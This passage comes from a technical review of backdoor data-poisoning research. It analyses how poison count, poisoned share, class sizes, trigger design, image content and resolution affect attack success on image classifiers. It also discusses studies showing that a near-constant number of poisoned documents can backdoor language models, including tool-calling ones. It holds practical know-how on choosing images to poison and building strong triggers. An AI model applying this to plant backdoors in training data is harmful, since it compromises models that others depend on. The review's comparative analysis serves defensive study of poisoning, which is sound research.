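Turner and colleagues altered 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class. With 75 images, their label-consistent attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes, whereas the plain patch with true labels mostly failed even with 1,250. When they made the patch fainter, 75 images of the "dog" class were no longer enough, but 300 were. The dirty-label patch attack worked very well with about 75. The number of images an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the labels and the trigger, even within a single dataset.

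When all 5,000 images of the target class were altered, the network came to recognise that class by the trigger alone and misclassified ordinary images of it. On CIFAR-10 this could lower clean accuracy by up to ten percentage points, which a victim would probably notice. Losing one of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes would lower clean accuracy by at most half a point. An attacker who has to poison a whole class may therefore be harder to catch on a dataset with many classes, unless the victim checks accuracy class by class.

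For the checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, most of the effect came from the first altered image, which alone gave a success rate of 74%. Yang and colleagues found a much steeper curve for the 100-class ImageNet subset in the range they tested. Going from 460 to 520 images, an increase of 13%, raised the success rate from 59% to 84%. With a trigger of 24/255 at test time instead of 16/255, the same increase raised the rate from 74% to 98%.

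The shape of these curves affects comparisons between datasets, because the same poisoning budget can fall on the flat part of one dataset's curve and the steep part of another's. With 60 fewer altered images on the ImageNet subset, its 12-point gap to CIFAR-10 would have been 36 points.

Once an attack's success rate is high, poisoning more images raises it only slightly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, tested an attack whose trigger both disrupts the natural content of an image and adds an easily learned pattern. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with 300 poisoned images, 93% with 500 and 94% with 1,000.

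The choice of images can matter as much as their number. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) added a patch to 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded 37% of the time with randomly chosen images and 72% with images that a network had repeatedly learned and then forgotten during an earlier training run. With a refined version of this selection method, they report 96% success for the Narcissus attack with only two altered images.

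None of these curves can show which of the three measures matters, because doubling the poison count of a clean-label attack also doubles its global rate and its target-class rate when the dataset and target class are fixed.

### Keeping the share fixed while the dataset grows

Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the number of altered images while keeping them at 1% of the whole dataset, from 5 among 500 CIFAR-10 images to 500 among 50,000. They tested two backdoor attacks and two triggerless attacks, each in a setup close to the one in its original paper. The table gives the share of trials in which three of these attacks succeeded.

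| Altered images | Training images | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger | Convex Polytope (triggerless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 26% | 100% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 88% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | 55% | 82% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4% | 56% | 76% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30% | 59% | 55% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68% | 62% | 43% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92% | 53% | 26% |

They found no consistent trend across the attacks and concluded that the percentage of poisoned data is not a fair measure of an attacker's budget. But the lack of a trend comes from combining different kinds of attack. Both backdoor attacks did better on the larger datasets, while Convex Polytope did worse. The label-consistent attack barely worked up to 200 images, and then its success rate rose to 92%. With about 50 trials at each size, chance can't explain a rise that large. The hidden-trigger attack made most of its gains early,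 and its small drop at the end could be noise.

One reason the count could matter more than the share is that training uses every image once in each pass over the data, so the trigger appears $m$ times per pass, however many clean images there are. In the label-consistent runs, which used 100 passes, the number of appearances rose from 500 to 50,000.

Since the number of passes stayed the same, the larger dataset gave the network about 39,000 weight updates instead of 400, as well as more poisoned images. A network trained from scratch on 500 photographs also learns little about ordinary images, and even less about a faint regularity in five of them. The experiment is strong evidence that poisoning a fixed share of the images doesn't guarantee a fixed success rate, but it doesn't show that the poison count alone caused the rise.

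A larger poison budget, however it is measured, doesn't help if the trigger is too weak for the setting. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test by fine-tuning networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, with pixel changes limited to 8/255. Neither backdoor attack succeeded in more than 10% of trials at any dataset size. When they raised the poison count in a dataset of 2,500 images, the label-consistent attack succeeded in 5% of trials with 50 altered images, 2% with 100 and 1% with 250, which is every image in the target class at that size.

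### Count against share

*SilentCall* (2026) directly tests the effect of poison count by varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately, using a language model that calls software tools. Its 161 training runs combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a backdoor counted as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the poisoned share of the data.

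The pattern also holds at a much larger scale. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The larger models trained on more clean text, so the poisoned share fell about 22-fold, from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, without making the attack less successful.

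These results probably apply better to dirty-label attacks on images than to clean-label ones, where the trigger competes with the clean images of the target class and the number of those images could matter. Wu, Sun and colleagues used the same two clean-label triggers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which provides a rough check. The table gives their results with randomly chosen images.

| Dataset | Poison count | Global rate | Target-class rate | Patch | Blend |
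|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.2% | 20% | 7.49% | 40.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 37.24% | 53.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 0.5% | 50% | 51.49% | 65.55% |

CIFAR-10 had the middle success rate of the three rows for both triggers. Ranking the rows by poison count or global rate would put it highest, and ranking them by target-class rate would put it lowest. Multiplying the count by the target-class rate gives the right order, but three rows can't establish a formula, and the two datasets also differ in their images and number of classes.

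The patch results are also noisy. Another table in the same paper gives 20.47% for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 experiment, although this would still put CIFAR-10 in the middle. The paper's tests of defences used three times as many randomly placed poisons (1,500), but the undefended patch attack reached only 18.8%, though the training setup may have been different.

Theoretical work also uses both kinds of measure. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) contrasts earlier guarantees that are tightest when the poisoned share is large with others that need only a constant, though possibly large, number of poisoned examples. It proves that a single example can suffice for the simple models in its title. For clean-label attacks on image classifiers, Yu and colleagues derived an upper limit on the rate at which a triggered image escapes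 the target class. Without its constants and the terms that depend on the trigger's design, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\bar{L} + R\right) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target-class rate, $\bar{L}$ is the average loss on the poisoned training set, and $R$ measures the network's flexibility, which usually matters less as the dataset grows. The limit holds with probability roughly $1 - \delta$.

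The first term contains the share because the average loss can be low even when the loss on a small group of images is high. If 1% of the images are poisoned, their average loss can be up to 100 times the overall average. The second term contains the count, since $N\alpha$ equals $Km$ when the classes are the same size. For a given number of classes, this term depends only on how many images the attacker altered. The formula gives an upper limit and can't predict the success rate, but it makes it less surprising that neither the share nor the count works alone.

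### Unbalanced classes

Datasets with classes of unequal size offer another way to distinguish between the measures. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, ran a dirty-label patch attack on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset with about 6,000 training images per class. They shrank nine of the ten classes, leaving the target class, the digit 0, as the largest. In one series of experiments, they always patched and relabelled 18 images from the smaller classes. Attack success rose as the imbalance grew, up to a ratio of 200 to 1.

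Shrinking the other classes also shrinks the whole dataset. If the largest class stayed at full size, the most unbalanced version had about 6,300 images instead of 60,000, and the same 18 poisoned images made up 0.29% of it instead of 0.03%. This higher global rate could explain the result. However, Lin and colleagues report that unbalanced datasets were also more vulnerable when they fixed the global rate. At 0.3%, the attacker would have had about 180 poisoned images in the balanced dataset and 19 in the most unbalanced one, so the attack worked better with fewer poisoned images at the same rate.

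Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the largest class, which makes it easier to push an image into that class. But as on CelebA-8, ordinary errors that favour the largest class could inflate the success rate without a backdoor. Separating the two effects requires measuring the success rate on an unpoisoned network trained on equally unbalanced data.

Imbalance can also work against the attacker. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) analysed attackers who control both the data and the training. If they pick images at random from the whole dataset, most come from the large classes, so the network is rarely trained to change its answer for images from the small classes. When the target class is small, relabelled images can outnumber the genuine ones, which makes it harder to keep the network accurate on that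 class. Lin and colleagues' attacker avoided both problems by taking images only from the small classes and using the largest as the target.

For clean-label attacks, *Wicked Oddities* (2024) compares four target classes of different sizes in a 43-class dataset, presumably GTSRB. The attacker added the SIG pattern to 10% of the target class each time, but success varied widely. It was 48.07% with 150 altered images in a class of 1,500, 43.87% with 90 in a class of 900, 1.66% with 30 in a class of 300, and 16.30% with 15 in a class of 150. The number of altered images explains the large fall, but not why success was higher in the smallest class than in the class of 300. The comparison includes only one class of each size, and some traffic signs may make better targets than others.

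### Classes in the task and classes under attack

Most of these attacks have one target class, however many classes the network can recognise. An attacker who wants to be able to send an image to any class has a different problem, because the poisoned images must cover all the targets. If the attacker spreads $m$ images over $T$ target classes, each gets $m/T$ of them on average. With equal classes and a small budget, the average target-class rate is then about

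$$\frac{K}{T} \cdot \frac{m}{N}$$

At a fixed global rate, adding classes to the task raises this rate when there is one target class, but not when every class is a target, because $K/T$ is then always 1.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) studies attacks on every class of ImageNet and of larger datasets drawn from the same source. The baseline attack gives each class its own unrelated random patch. The new method gives similar triggers to classes that a separate network represents similarly, so an image poisoned for one class helps the attacked network learn the triggers of related classes. Both attacks use false labels. The table gives the average success rate over all target classes.

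| Classes | Poison count | Global rate | Poisoned images per class | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 0.1% | 80.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 2.1% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.40% | 6 | 99.98% | 99.73% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 0.22% | 3 | 0.03% | 91.75% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.15% | 2 | 0.02% | 47.31% |

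Between 2,000 and 4,000 classes, the baseline's success rate falls to about chance, which is 0.025% for 4,000 classes. This doesn't mean that a 4,000-class task resists an ordinary attack, because doubling the number of targets also halved the poisoned images for each, from six to three, while the dataset grew from 3.0 to 5.5 million images.

Across all six rows, the baseline worked with six or more images per class and failed with five or fewer. Schneider and colleagues found that networks learned the separate patches only late in training, once they had begun to memorise their training data, which fits this all-or-nothing pattern. But the global rate separates the successes from the failures equally well, because the classes are all of similar size and the rate therefore rises and falls with the number of images per class.

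A further test shows how the new method works with so few images. On the 1,000-class dataset, Schneider and colleagues poisoned one image for each of 100 classes and varied the number for the other 900. As that number grew, the attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%. When the triggers were unrelated patches, poisoning the other classes didn't help. When triggers share parts, counting only the poisoned images in a target class can therefore understate how much poisoned data contributes to the attack on that class.

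Schneider and colleagues expect still larger datasets to need a smaller poisoned share, but their results don't clearly support this. With two images per class and a global rate of about 0.15%, the new method succeeded 80.1% of the time on 1,000 classes and 47.31% on 6,000, even though the larger dataset had six times as many poisoned images. Dataset size wasn't the only difference, because they used a larger network for the larger datasets and a different model to design the triggers. They also note that their triggers are too short to distinguish all 1,000 classes. This problem would be worse with 6,000.

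### Do small classes protect a dataset?

Yang and colleagues call CIFAR-100 a difficult dataset because each class has only 500 training images, which limits how many images a clean-label attacker can alter. This limit matters only if the attack needs more images than the class contains, and their own attack worked by altering a tenth of the class.

The limit could matter more for a weak trigger. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with true labels, the standard patch needed 70% of a CIFAR-10 class, which is 3,500 images, or seven times the size of a CIFAR-100 class. But the patch needs far fewer images on CIFAR-100, where 250 gave a success rate of 51% in Wu, Sun and colleagues' experiments.

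Each altered image is 0.2% of a CIFAR-100 class and 0.02% of a CIFAR-10 class. An attacker has fewer images to alter in a CIFAR-100 class, but each one replaces a larger share of the clean images. In the patch experiments, that larger share seems to have made up for the smaller number of altered images.

Small classes also give an attacker fewer images to choose from. With 100 altered CIFAR-100 images, Wu, Sun and colleagues' best selection method raised the patch's success rate from 7% to 80%. With 250 images, half the class, the best method raised it from 51% to 85%. This gain was less than half as large in percentage points, partly because a random half of a class already includes many of its most useful images.

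A large target class doesn't protect a dataset from backdoors, since the checkerboard attack always succeeded on CelebA-8 even though nearly all the images in the target class were clean.

There is less evidence on the number of classes. Attack success fell from UCF-10 to UCF-101, which suggests that extra classes can defeat a weak trigger when the poison count stays the same, but a stronger trigger still worked on UCF-101. Among image datasets, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset both have 100 classes. The attack succeeded less often on the ImageNet subset, even though the subset has larger classes and Yang and colleagues used a stronger trigger and a larger budget by all three measures there. A smaller budget, smaller classes or more classes can't explain that gap, so the main candidates are the resolution and content of the images and how the networks were trained on them.

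## How a trigger competes with the content of the images

In most explanations based on image content, the trigger competes with the natural content of the image. During training, a network can lower its loss on a poisoned image by using either one to predict the target label, and it learns the backdoor if the trigger is easier to use.

Competition matters most in clean-label attacks, where the natural features also predict the label. Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks to their arbitrary triggers. A pattern unrelated to the target class is no easier to learn than the natural features, so the network learns it only if many images contain it.

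### The trigger as one feature among many

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nothing in principle separates a trigger from a natural feature of the data. To illustrate, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Some natural features work as triggers without any tampering with the training data. A tennis ball added to a picture of a fish can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes "deer" a likely answer.

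They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ by the effect of one more example. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin in favour of the training label, on images that have the feature, when exactly $k$ training images contain it. The strength is then

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Their main assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training images. They argue that a stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for a defence to single out the weaker one. They also point out that $g$ must be low when no training image contains the trigger and high when all the poisoned images are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

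A very successful trigger can have little measured strength, because strength here means the effect of adding one more poisoned image. In one of their eight CIFAR-10 tests, Khaddaj and colleagues used 2,500 falsely labelled images and trained each model on a random half of the data. With about 1,250 poisoned images already in the training set, one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the attack worked very well. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the strength became clearly positive.

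A second assumption is that the effects of individual training images on a model's output roughly add up. This let Khaddaj and colleagues estimate strength from 100,000 models per setting, each trained on a random subset. The estimates separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly in seven of the eight settings, and in the eighth after the change to 30%. This check shows that poisoned images reinforce one another, but it doesn't compare the trigger with other features. They found better evidence by searching for the groups of images that reinforce one another most, without using any information about which images were poisoned. Depending on the setting, a random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one 74% to 96% of the time.

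The assumption applies only to features that are equally common, so it doesn't cover clean-label attacks, where the trigger might be on 20 images and the wings on nearly 5,000. The eight tests support treating a trigger as a feature, but because they all used CIFAR-10, they don't show whether the same trigger is relatively stronger in one dataset than in another.

### Poisoning images that are hard to classify

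If natural content competes with the trigger, an attack should work better on images whose content is hard for the network to connect with the label. The size of the gradient, $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the label, leads to the same prediction. An image with $p = 0.3$ produces a gradient 14 times as large as one with $p = 0.95$.

*Wicked Oddities* tests this by fixing the trigger and the number of poisoned images and changing only which target-class images receive the trigger. The researchers ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by how far a network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label. They then added the SIG wave pattern to a tenth of the class. The attack's success rate rose as they restricted the choice to harder images, those with predictions farther from the label.

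Their main method does not need a network trained on the same task. It uses a network pretrained on other images to score how much each image differs from the rest of its class, then picks the images that differ most. This score has a correlation of 0.50 with the first measure of difficulty, so it is a rough substitute for that measure. The table gives the method's success rates on a ResNet-18, with a network pretrained without labels.

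| Dataset | Trigger | Share of target class altered | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 10% | 45.01% | 91.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 10% | 37.55% | 52.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 10% | 60.54% | 80.59% |
| GTSRB | Patch | 10% | 5.80% | 10.91% |
| GTSRB | Blend | 10% | 41.54% | 47.97% |
| GTSRB | SIG | 10% | 48.07% | 57.12% |
| PubFig, 50 classes | SIG | 20% | 13.20% | 24.92% |
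| PubFig, 50 classes | SIG | 50% | 29.31% | 62.09% |

Hard images did better in every row. The experimenters also tested Narcissus with easy images. With 25 altered images on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 13.06% of the time on easy images, 56.16% on random ones and 89.65% on hard ones. On Tiny-ImageNet the rates were 1.88%, 90.40% and 95.78%. The choice of images within one dataset can therefore matter as much as the choice of dataset. Random images did almost as well as hard ones on Tiny-ImageNet, perhaps because a random sample of such a varied class contains enough hard ones.

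This is good evidence that the content of the poisoned images matters, but competition is only one possible explanation. A picture that looks unlike the rest of its class may look more like pictures of other classes, which are the ones used to score the attack. A trigger learned on unusual birds might therefore transfer more easily to trucks and cats. The experiments don't separate this explanation from competition.

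The patch gained 47 points from selection on CIFAR-10 but only 5 on traffic signs. Competition could explain this, because the network classifies about 99% of ordinary signs correctly and even the hardest images in the class may be easy for it. The gap could also arise because the pretrained network was trained on ordinary photographs and may not identify hard signs well, or because the attacker altered only 150 signs, compared with 500 CIFAR-10 images.

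A trigger can also succeed without being learned before the natural content of the images. Yang and colleagues tested a defence that looks for training images with unusually low loss early in training, since poisoned images often have this property. On CIFAR-10, the losses of images with the checkerboard trigger were similar to those of clean images or higher, and the attack still succeeded 97.63% of the time after the defence. So it may be enough for the network to learn the trigger at some point and keep it.

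If the same argument holds for whole datasets, those that are harder to classify should be easier to backdoor. Yang and colleagues' unpoisoned networks had a clean accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10, 79% on CelebA-8, 77% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on the ImageNet subset. CelebA-8 is harder to classify than CIFAR-10 and easier to attack, as expected, but the ImageNet subset is the hardest of the four both to classify and to attack with the checkerboard. The difficulty of the natural content therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how much the trigger stands out from that content must also matter.

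### Measuring a trigger against natural variation

A change of 10 brightness levels is easy to detect in pixels that hardly vary from image to image, and hard to detect in pixels that vary a lot. To put a number on this, write the trigger as a vector $v$ that lists the change to each pixel value, and write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the images, which records how much each pixel value varies and how pairs of them vary together. The strength of the trigger relative to natural variation is

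$$T(v) = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This is the highest signal-to-noise ratio that any weighted sum of pixel values can have. The signal is how much the trigger changes the sum, and the noise is the sum's standard deviation across ordinary images.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough for an example. Suppose that each has a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels and that their correlation is 0.96, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Then

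$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2500 & 2400 \\ 2400 & 2500 \end{pmatrix}$$

One trigger brightens both pixels by 10 levels, so $v = (10, 10)$. This raises their sum by 20. The sum has a standard deviation of about 99 in ordinary images, so $T = 20/99 \approx 0.2$. Another trigger brightens one pixel by 10 levels and darkens the other by 10, so $v = (10, -10)$. This changes the difference between them by 20. The difference has a standard deviation of only 14, so $T = 20/14 \approx 1.4$. Both triggers change each pixel by the same amount, but the second is seven times as strong relative to natural variation.

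Yang and colleagues arrived at the checkerboard by looking for the pattern that best separates triggered from ordinary images under a limit on the change to each pixel. They maximise $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, which is the square of $T$. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses $T$ itself in a theory of how strong a trigger must be. The two definitions differ slightly, because Yang and colleagues take $\Sigma$ over natural images in general, while Seddik and Seddik take it within a class.

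Seddik and Seddik describe $T$ backwards in their text. They write that $T$ is large for a trigger "hidden in the noise", along directions in which the data already vary, and later that such a trigger is easier for the attacker. By their formula, $T$ is small in those directions, as with the first trigger in the example, and the attacker needs a larger change. Their theorems use the formula, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

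### Does the measure predict which patterns work?

Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and a perturbation bound of 10/255. For two of the patterns they estimated $\Sigma$ from the CIFAR-10 images themselves and searched numerically for the pattern with the largest $T$. For the checkerboard they replaced the real covariance with a simple model of smooth images, which scores a brightness pattern $g$ by

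$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours}} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The first sum runs over pairs of adjacent pixels and is largest when every pixel has the opposite sign to its neighbours, which is true only of a checkerboard. The neighbour contrast in the table is that first sum as a percentage of the checkerboard's, calculated from the patterns.

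| Pattern | Neighbour contrast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, single pixels | 100% | 95.72% |
| Largest $T$ from CIFAR-10, brightness only | – | 93.48% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2-pixel blocks | 48% | 33.93% |
| Largest $T$ from CIFAR-10, any colours | – | 10.23% |
| Black-and-white random noise | about 50% | 4.15% |
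| Coloured random noise | about 17% | 0.64% |

The measure succeeds when the pattern can change only brightness. Maximising $T$ on the real covariance then gives a near-checkerboard that works almost as well as an actual checkerboard.

But a large $T$ is not sufficient. The pattern with the largest $T$, with no restriction on colour, succeeded only 10.23% of the time. It uses colour combinations that rarely vary in photographs, which makes them statistically conspicuous. Yang and colleagues had expected that such combinations might not give networks a stable cue. This result supports restricting the trigger to brightness, but it doesn't show why networks learn the coloured pattern so poorly.

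The middle of the table is also hard to explain with the smoothness model. Stripes, blocks and black-and-white noise all have about half the checkerboard's contrast, yet their success rates range from 4% to 84%. The regular patterns all did better than the noise, perhaps because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image and can recognise a repeating pattern from any part of it. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why vertical stripes did 26 points better than horizontal ones.

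$T$ measures how easily a simple statistical detector could find the trigger, but a neural network trained on the image labels won't necessarily become such a detector.

### How the required trigger strength depends on the poison share

Seddik and Seddik work out what a very simple model does. Their data have two classes, each a cloud of points with a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the same covariance. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by $\alpha v$ and gives them the other class's label. Here $v$ has length one, so $\alpha$ is the size of the trigger in pixel units and $A = \alpha T$ is its strength relative to natural variation. The model is a single artificial neuron,

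$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

and the sign of its output decides the class. The first term is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. The second responds to large values along one direction $u$, which plays the part of a learned feature, and $\beta$ here sets how strongly the neuron uses it.

In the first case, the model learns no features, so $\beta = 0$. Seddik and Seddik assume a small poison share and a trigger that is statistically unrelated to the difference between the classes.

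1. The poisoned points tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi A$, since more points or a larger shift have more influence on training.
2. A triggered test point lies a distance $A$ along the same direction, so the tilt changes its output by an amount proportional to $\pi A \times A = \pi A^2$.
3. The success rate therefore stays the same as long as $\pi A^2$ does, which requires $A \propto \pi^{-1/2}$.

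Now let the neuron use a feature that points along the trigger.

1. Training gives the squared term a weight $\beta$ proportional to $\pi A^2$.
2. On a triggered test point the square itself is about $A^2$, so the change in output is proportional to $\pi A^2 \times A^2 = \pi A^4$.
3. Holding $\pi A^4$ constant requires only $A \propto \pi^{-1/4}$.

If the attacker's share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger for the model with fixed features but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger for the model with a learned feature. Learning features makes the network better at detecting the trigger, just as it does for any other pattern that predicts the label.

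The theorems also give the success rate. For a small share and a strong trigger, the model with a learned feature has a success rate close to

$$\Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4 + 4}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $S$ measures how far apart the classes are, with clean accuracy close to $\Phi(S)$. For fixed features the last fraction becomes $\pi A^2/(\pi A^2 + 2)$. The table applies these formulas to classes with $S = 1.5$, which means a clean accuracy of 93%, and an attacker who wants to succeed 90% of the time.

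| Poison share of the source class | Required $A$, fixed features | Required $A$, learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

Both fractions approach 1 as the trigger gets stronger, so the two models have the same maximum success rate. Feature learning only allows a weaker trigger to get close to it.

For comparing datasets, $T$ matters more than the exponents. Since $A = \alpha T$, a trigger with half the $T$ must be twice as large in pixel units to have the same effect. If the attacker can't enlarge it, they must instead raise the poison share by a factor of 4 with fixed features, or 16 with a learned one. In this model, even a modest difference in how much the images vary can greatly change how many of them an attacker must alter.

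The theory assumes that the learned feature points along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik checked this by also training the direction $u$, with a poison share $\pi$ of 10%. Its alignment with the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for a trigger of strength 4 and 0.64 for one of strength 16. Both values are high enough for the fourth-power effect to dominate, which requires an alignment above about $\pi^{1/4}$, or 0.56 at that share. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would have an alignment of about 0.02, so an untrained feature would barely respond to the trigger.

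### Tests of the theory

Seddik and Seddik tested the two laws on pairs of classes from MNIST (3 and 8), the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST (pullover and coat), and CIFAR-10 (ship and bird). They used the direction in which the images vary most as the trigger. By the formula, this direction has the smallest $T$ and is the worst for the attacker. They varied the poison share from 1% to 36% and searched for the trigger sizes that gave success rates of 60% and 90%. On all three datasets, the fitted exponents were about −1/4 with the learned feature and −1/2 without it, as the theory predicts.

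This test is weaker than the dataset names suggest, because the models weren't trained on real images. Seddik and Seddik estimated the averages and the covariance of each pair of classes, then drew 10,000 artificial training points from normal distributions with those values. The agreement confirms that the algebra holds for finite samples with realistic covariances, but not that real images behave like normal distributions. The lowest share tested was also 1% of a class, and the laws matter most at much lower shares.

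They also report success rates at fixed trigger sizes. The table shows these rates for a poison share of 1%, with the learned-feature model first in each cell.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Success, $\alpha = 1$ | Success, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 70% / 33% |
| MNIST | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 100% / 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 25% |
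| CIFAR-10 | 71% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 99% / 42% |

Some of the learned feature's large advantage may have another cause. According to the theorems, both models should have nearly the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST they differ by 12 points. Ordinary mistakes also inflate the CIFAR-10 success rates. A model with 66% clean accuracy misclassifies 34% of ordinary images, so the 33% success rate for fixed features at the smaller trigger size is not evidence of a backdoor.

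In a separate experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network on the same datasets, once with frozen features and once with trainable ones. The trainable version needed a smaller trigger at every poison share. This suggests that the direction of the effect holds beyond the single neuron, but it doesn't confirm the exact exponents.

Several assumptions limit how well the theory applies to the datasets in this field. It models only two classes, while CIFAR-100 has 100. It covers only dirty-label attacks, so the trigger never has to compete with the true features of the target class. It also assumes unlimited data, so its formulas include the fraction of the data that is poisoned but not the number of poisoned examples.

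The last of these matters because Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model. But the 22-fold fall in the poisoned share didn't require a stronger trigger in the language models, whereas under the −1/4 law the trigger would have had to become about 2.2 times stronger. In Seddik and Seddik's model, feature learning reduces how much the trigger must strengthen as the poisoned share falls, but the trigger must still strengthen.

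### Smooth faces and textured photographs

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the checkerboard stands out on CelebA-8 because faces are smooth. They did not test this, but it agrees with the formula. If the correlation between the two neighbouring pixels in the earlier example rises from 0.96 to 0.99, the usual difference between them halves, and $T$ for the opposite-sign trigger doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. Aligning the faces may also make the checkerboard stand out more, because it puts the eyes and mouth in the same place in every picture, which reduces the variation at each position.

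But smoothness can't make every trigger stand out. Skin tone and lighting vary a great deal in face images and change gradually across each picture, as the SIG wave does, so a gradual trigger should gain much less from smooth faces than a checkerboard does. The available results are compatible with this. SIG succeeded 7.17% of the time on CelebA-8, which may be no more than ordinary classification errors, and on PubFig it reached only 29.31% in *Wicked Oddities* with half of the target class altered at random. The two datasets differ in too many ways for these results to test the idea, but they do show that face datasets aren't always easy to backdoor.

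CelebA-8 may also be easy to backdoor because its natural features don't predict its labels reliably. The labels are based on makeup, mouth and smile attributes, which are matters of degree, so almost any consistent pattern may be able to compete with the natural features. This would help to explain why all ten attacks did better there than on CIFAR-10, including those with no fine pixel pattern. An experimenter could separate this explanation from smoothness by keeping the same photographs and changing the labels to something easier to recognise. That would make the natural features more predictive without changing the smoothness of the images.

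Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of backdooring the ImageNet subset to richer textures and higher resolution, the reverse of the explanation for faces. They state this as fact, without an experiment that varies either. The formula again implies that texture makes backdooring harder, because grass, fur and gravel contain large differences between neighbouring pixels, which hide a fine pattern. If texture lowered the correlation in the two-pixel example from 0.96 to 0.84, $T$ would fall by half, and under the fourth-power law the attacker would need 16 times the poison share. But Yang and colleagues estimated the real covariance only for CIFAR-10, so there is no measured value of $T$ for the ImageNet subset. A fair test of texture would have to hold resolution fixed, because resolution also affects how alike neighbouring pixels are.

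Diversity is harder to assess than texture because it could make a dataset either harder or easier to backdoor. A class whose photographs differ widely in background, angle and lighting has more natural variation, which lowers $T$ for many triggers. But it also has fewer reliable features of its own and more unusual images, which carry a trigger best. The second effect seems to have been strong in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment with Narcissus, since randomly chosen images worked almost as well as hard ones. With SIG, a weaker trigger, the attack on the same dataset succeeded only 13.80% of the time with random images and 38.54% with hard ones. Whether a varied dataset is easier to backdoor may therefore depend on the trigger, and a ranking based on one attack may not hold for another.

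## Image resolution

Researchers disagree about whether higher resolution makes a backdoor attack harder. Zhao and colleagues list high resolution among four conditions under which existing attacks are likely to fail, and Yang and colleagues give it as one reason the ImageNet subset was the hardest of their four datasets to attack. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, think PubFig's larger input gave them more freedom in designing the trigger.

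Part of the disagreement comes from the word "resolution" itself, because going from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels changes at least four things, some of which help the attacker and some of which don't. A patch with a fixed number of pixels covers less of the picture. A trigger that covers the whole picture can make a larger total change. Genuine photographs of the larger size contain finer detail. Training programs also usually crop and resize large photographs, which can damage a trigger.

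### How much of the picture a patch covers

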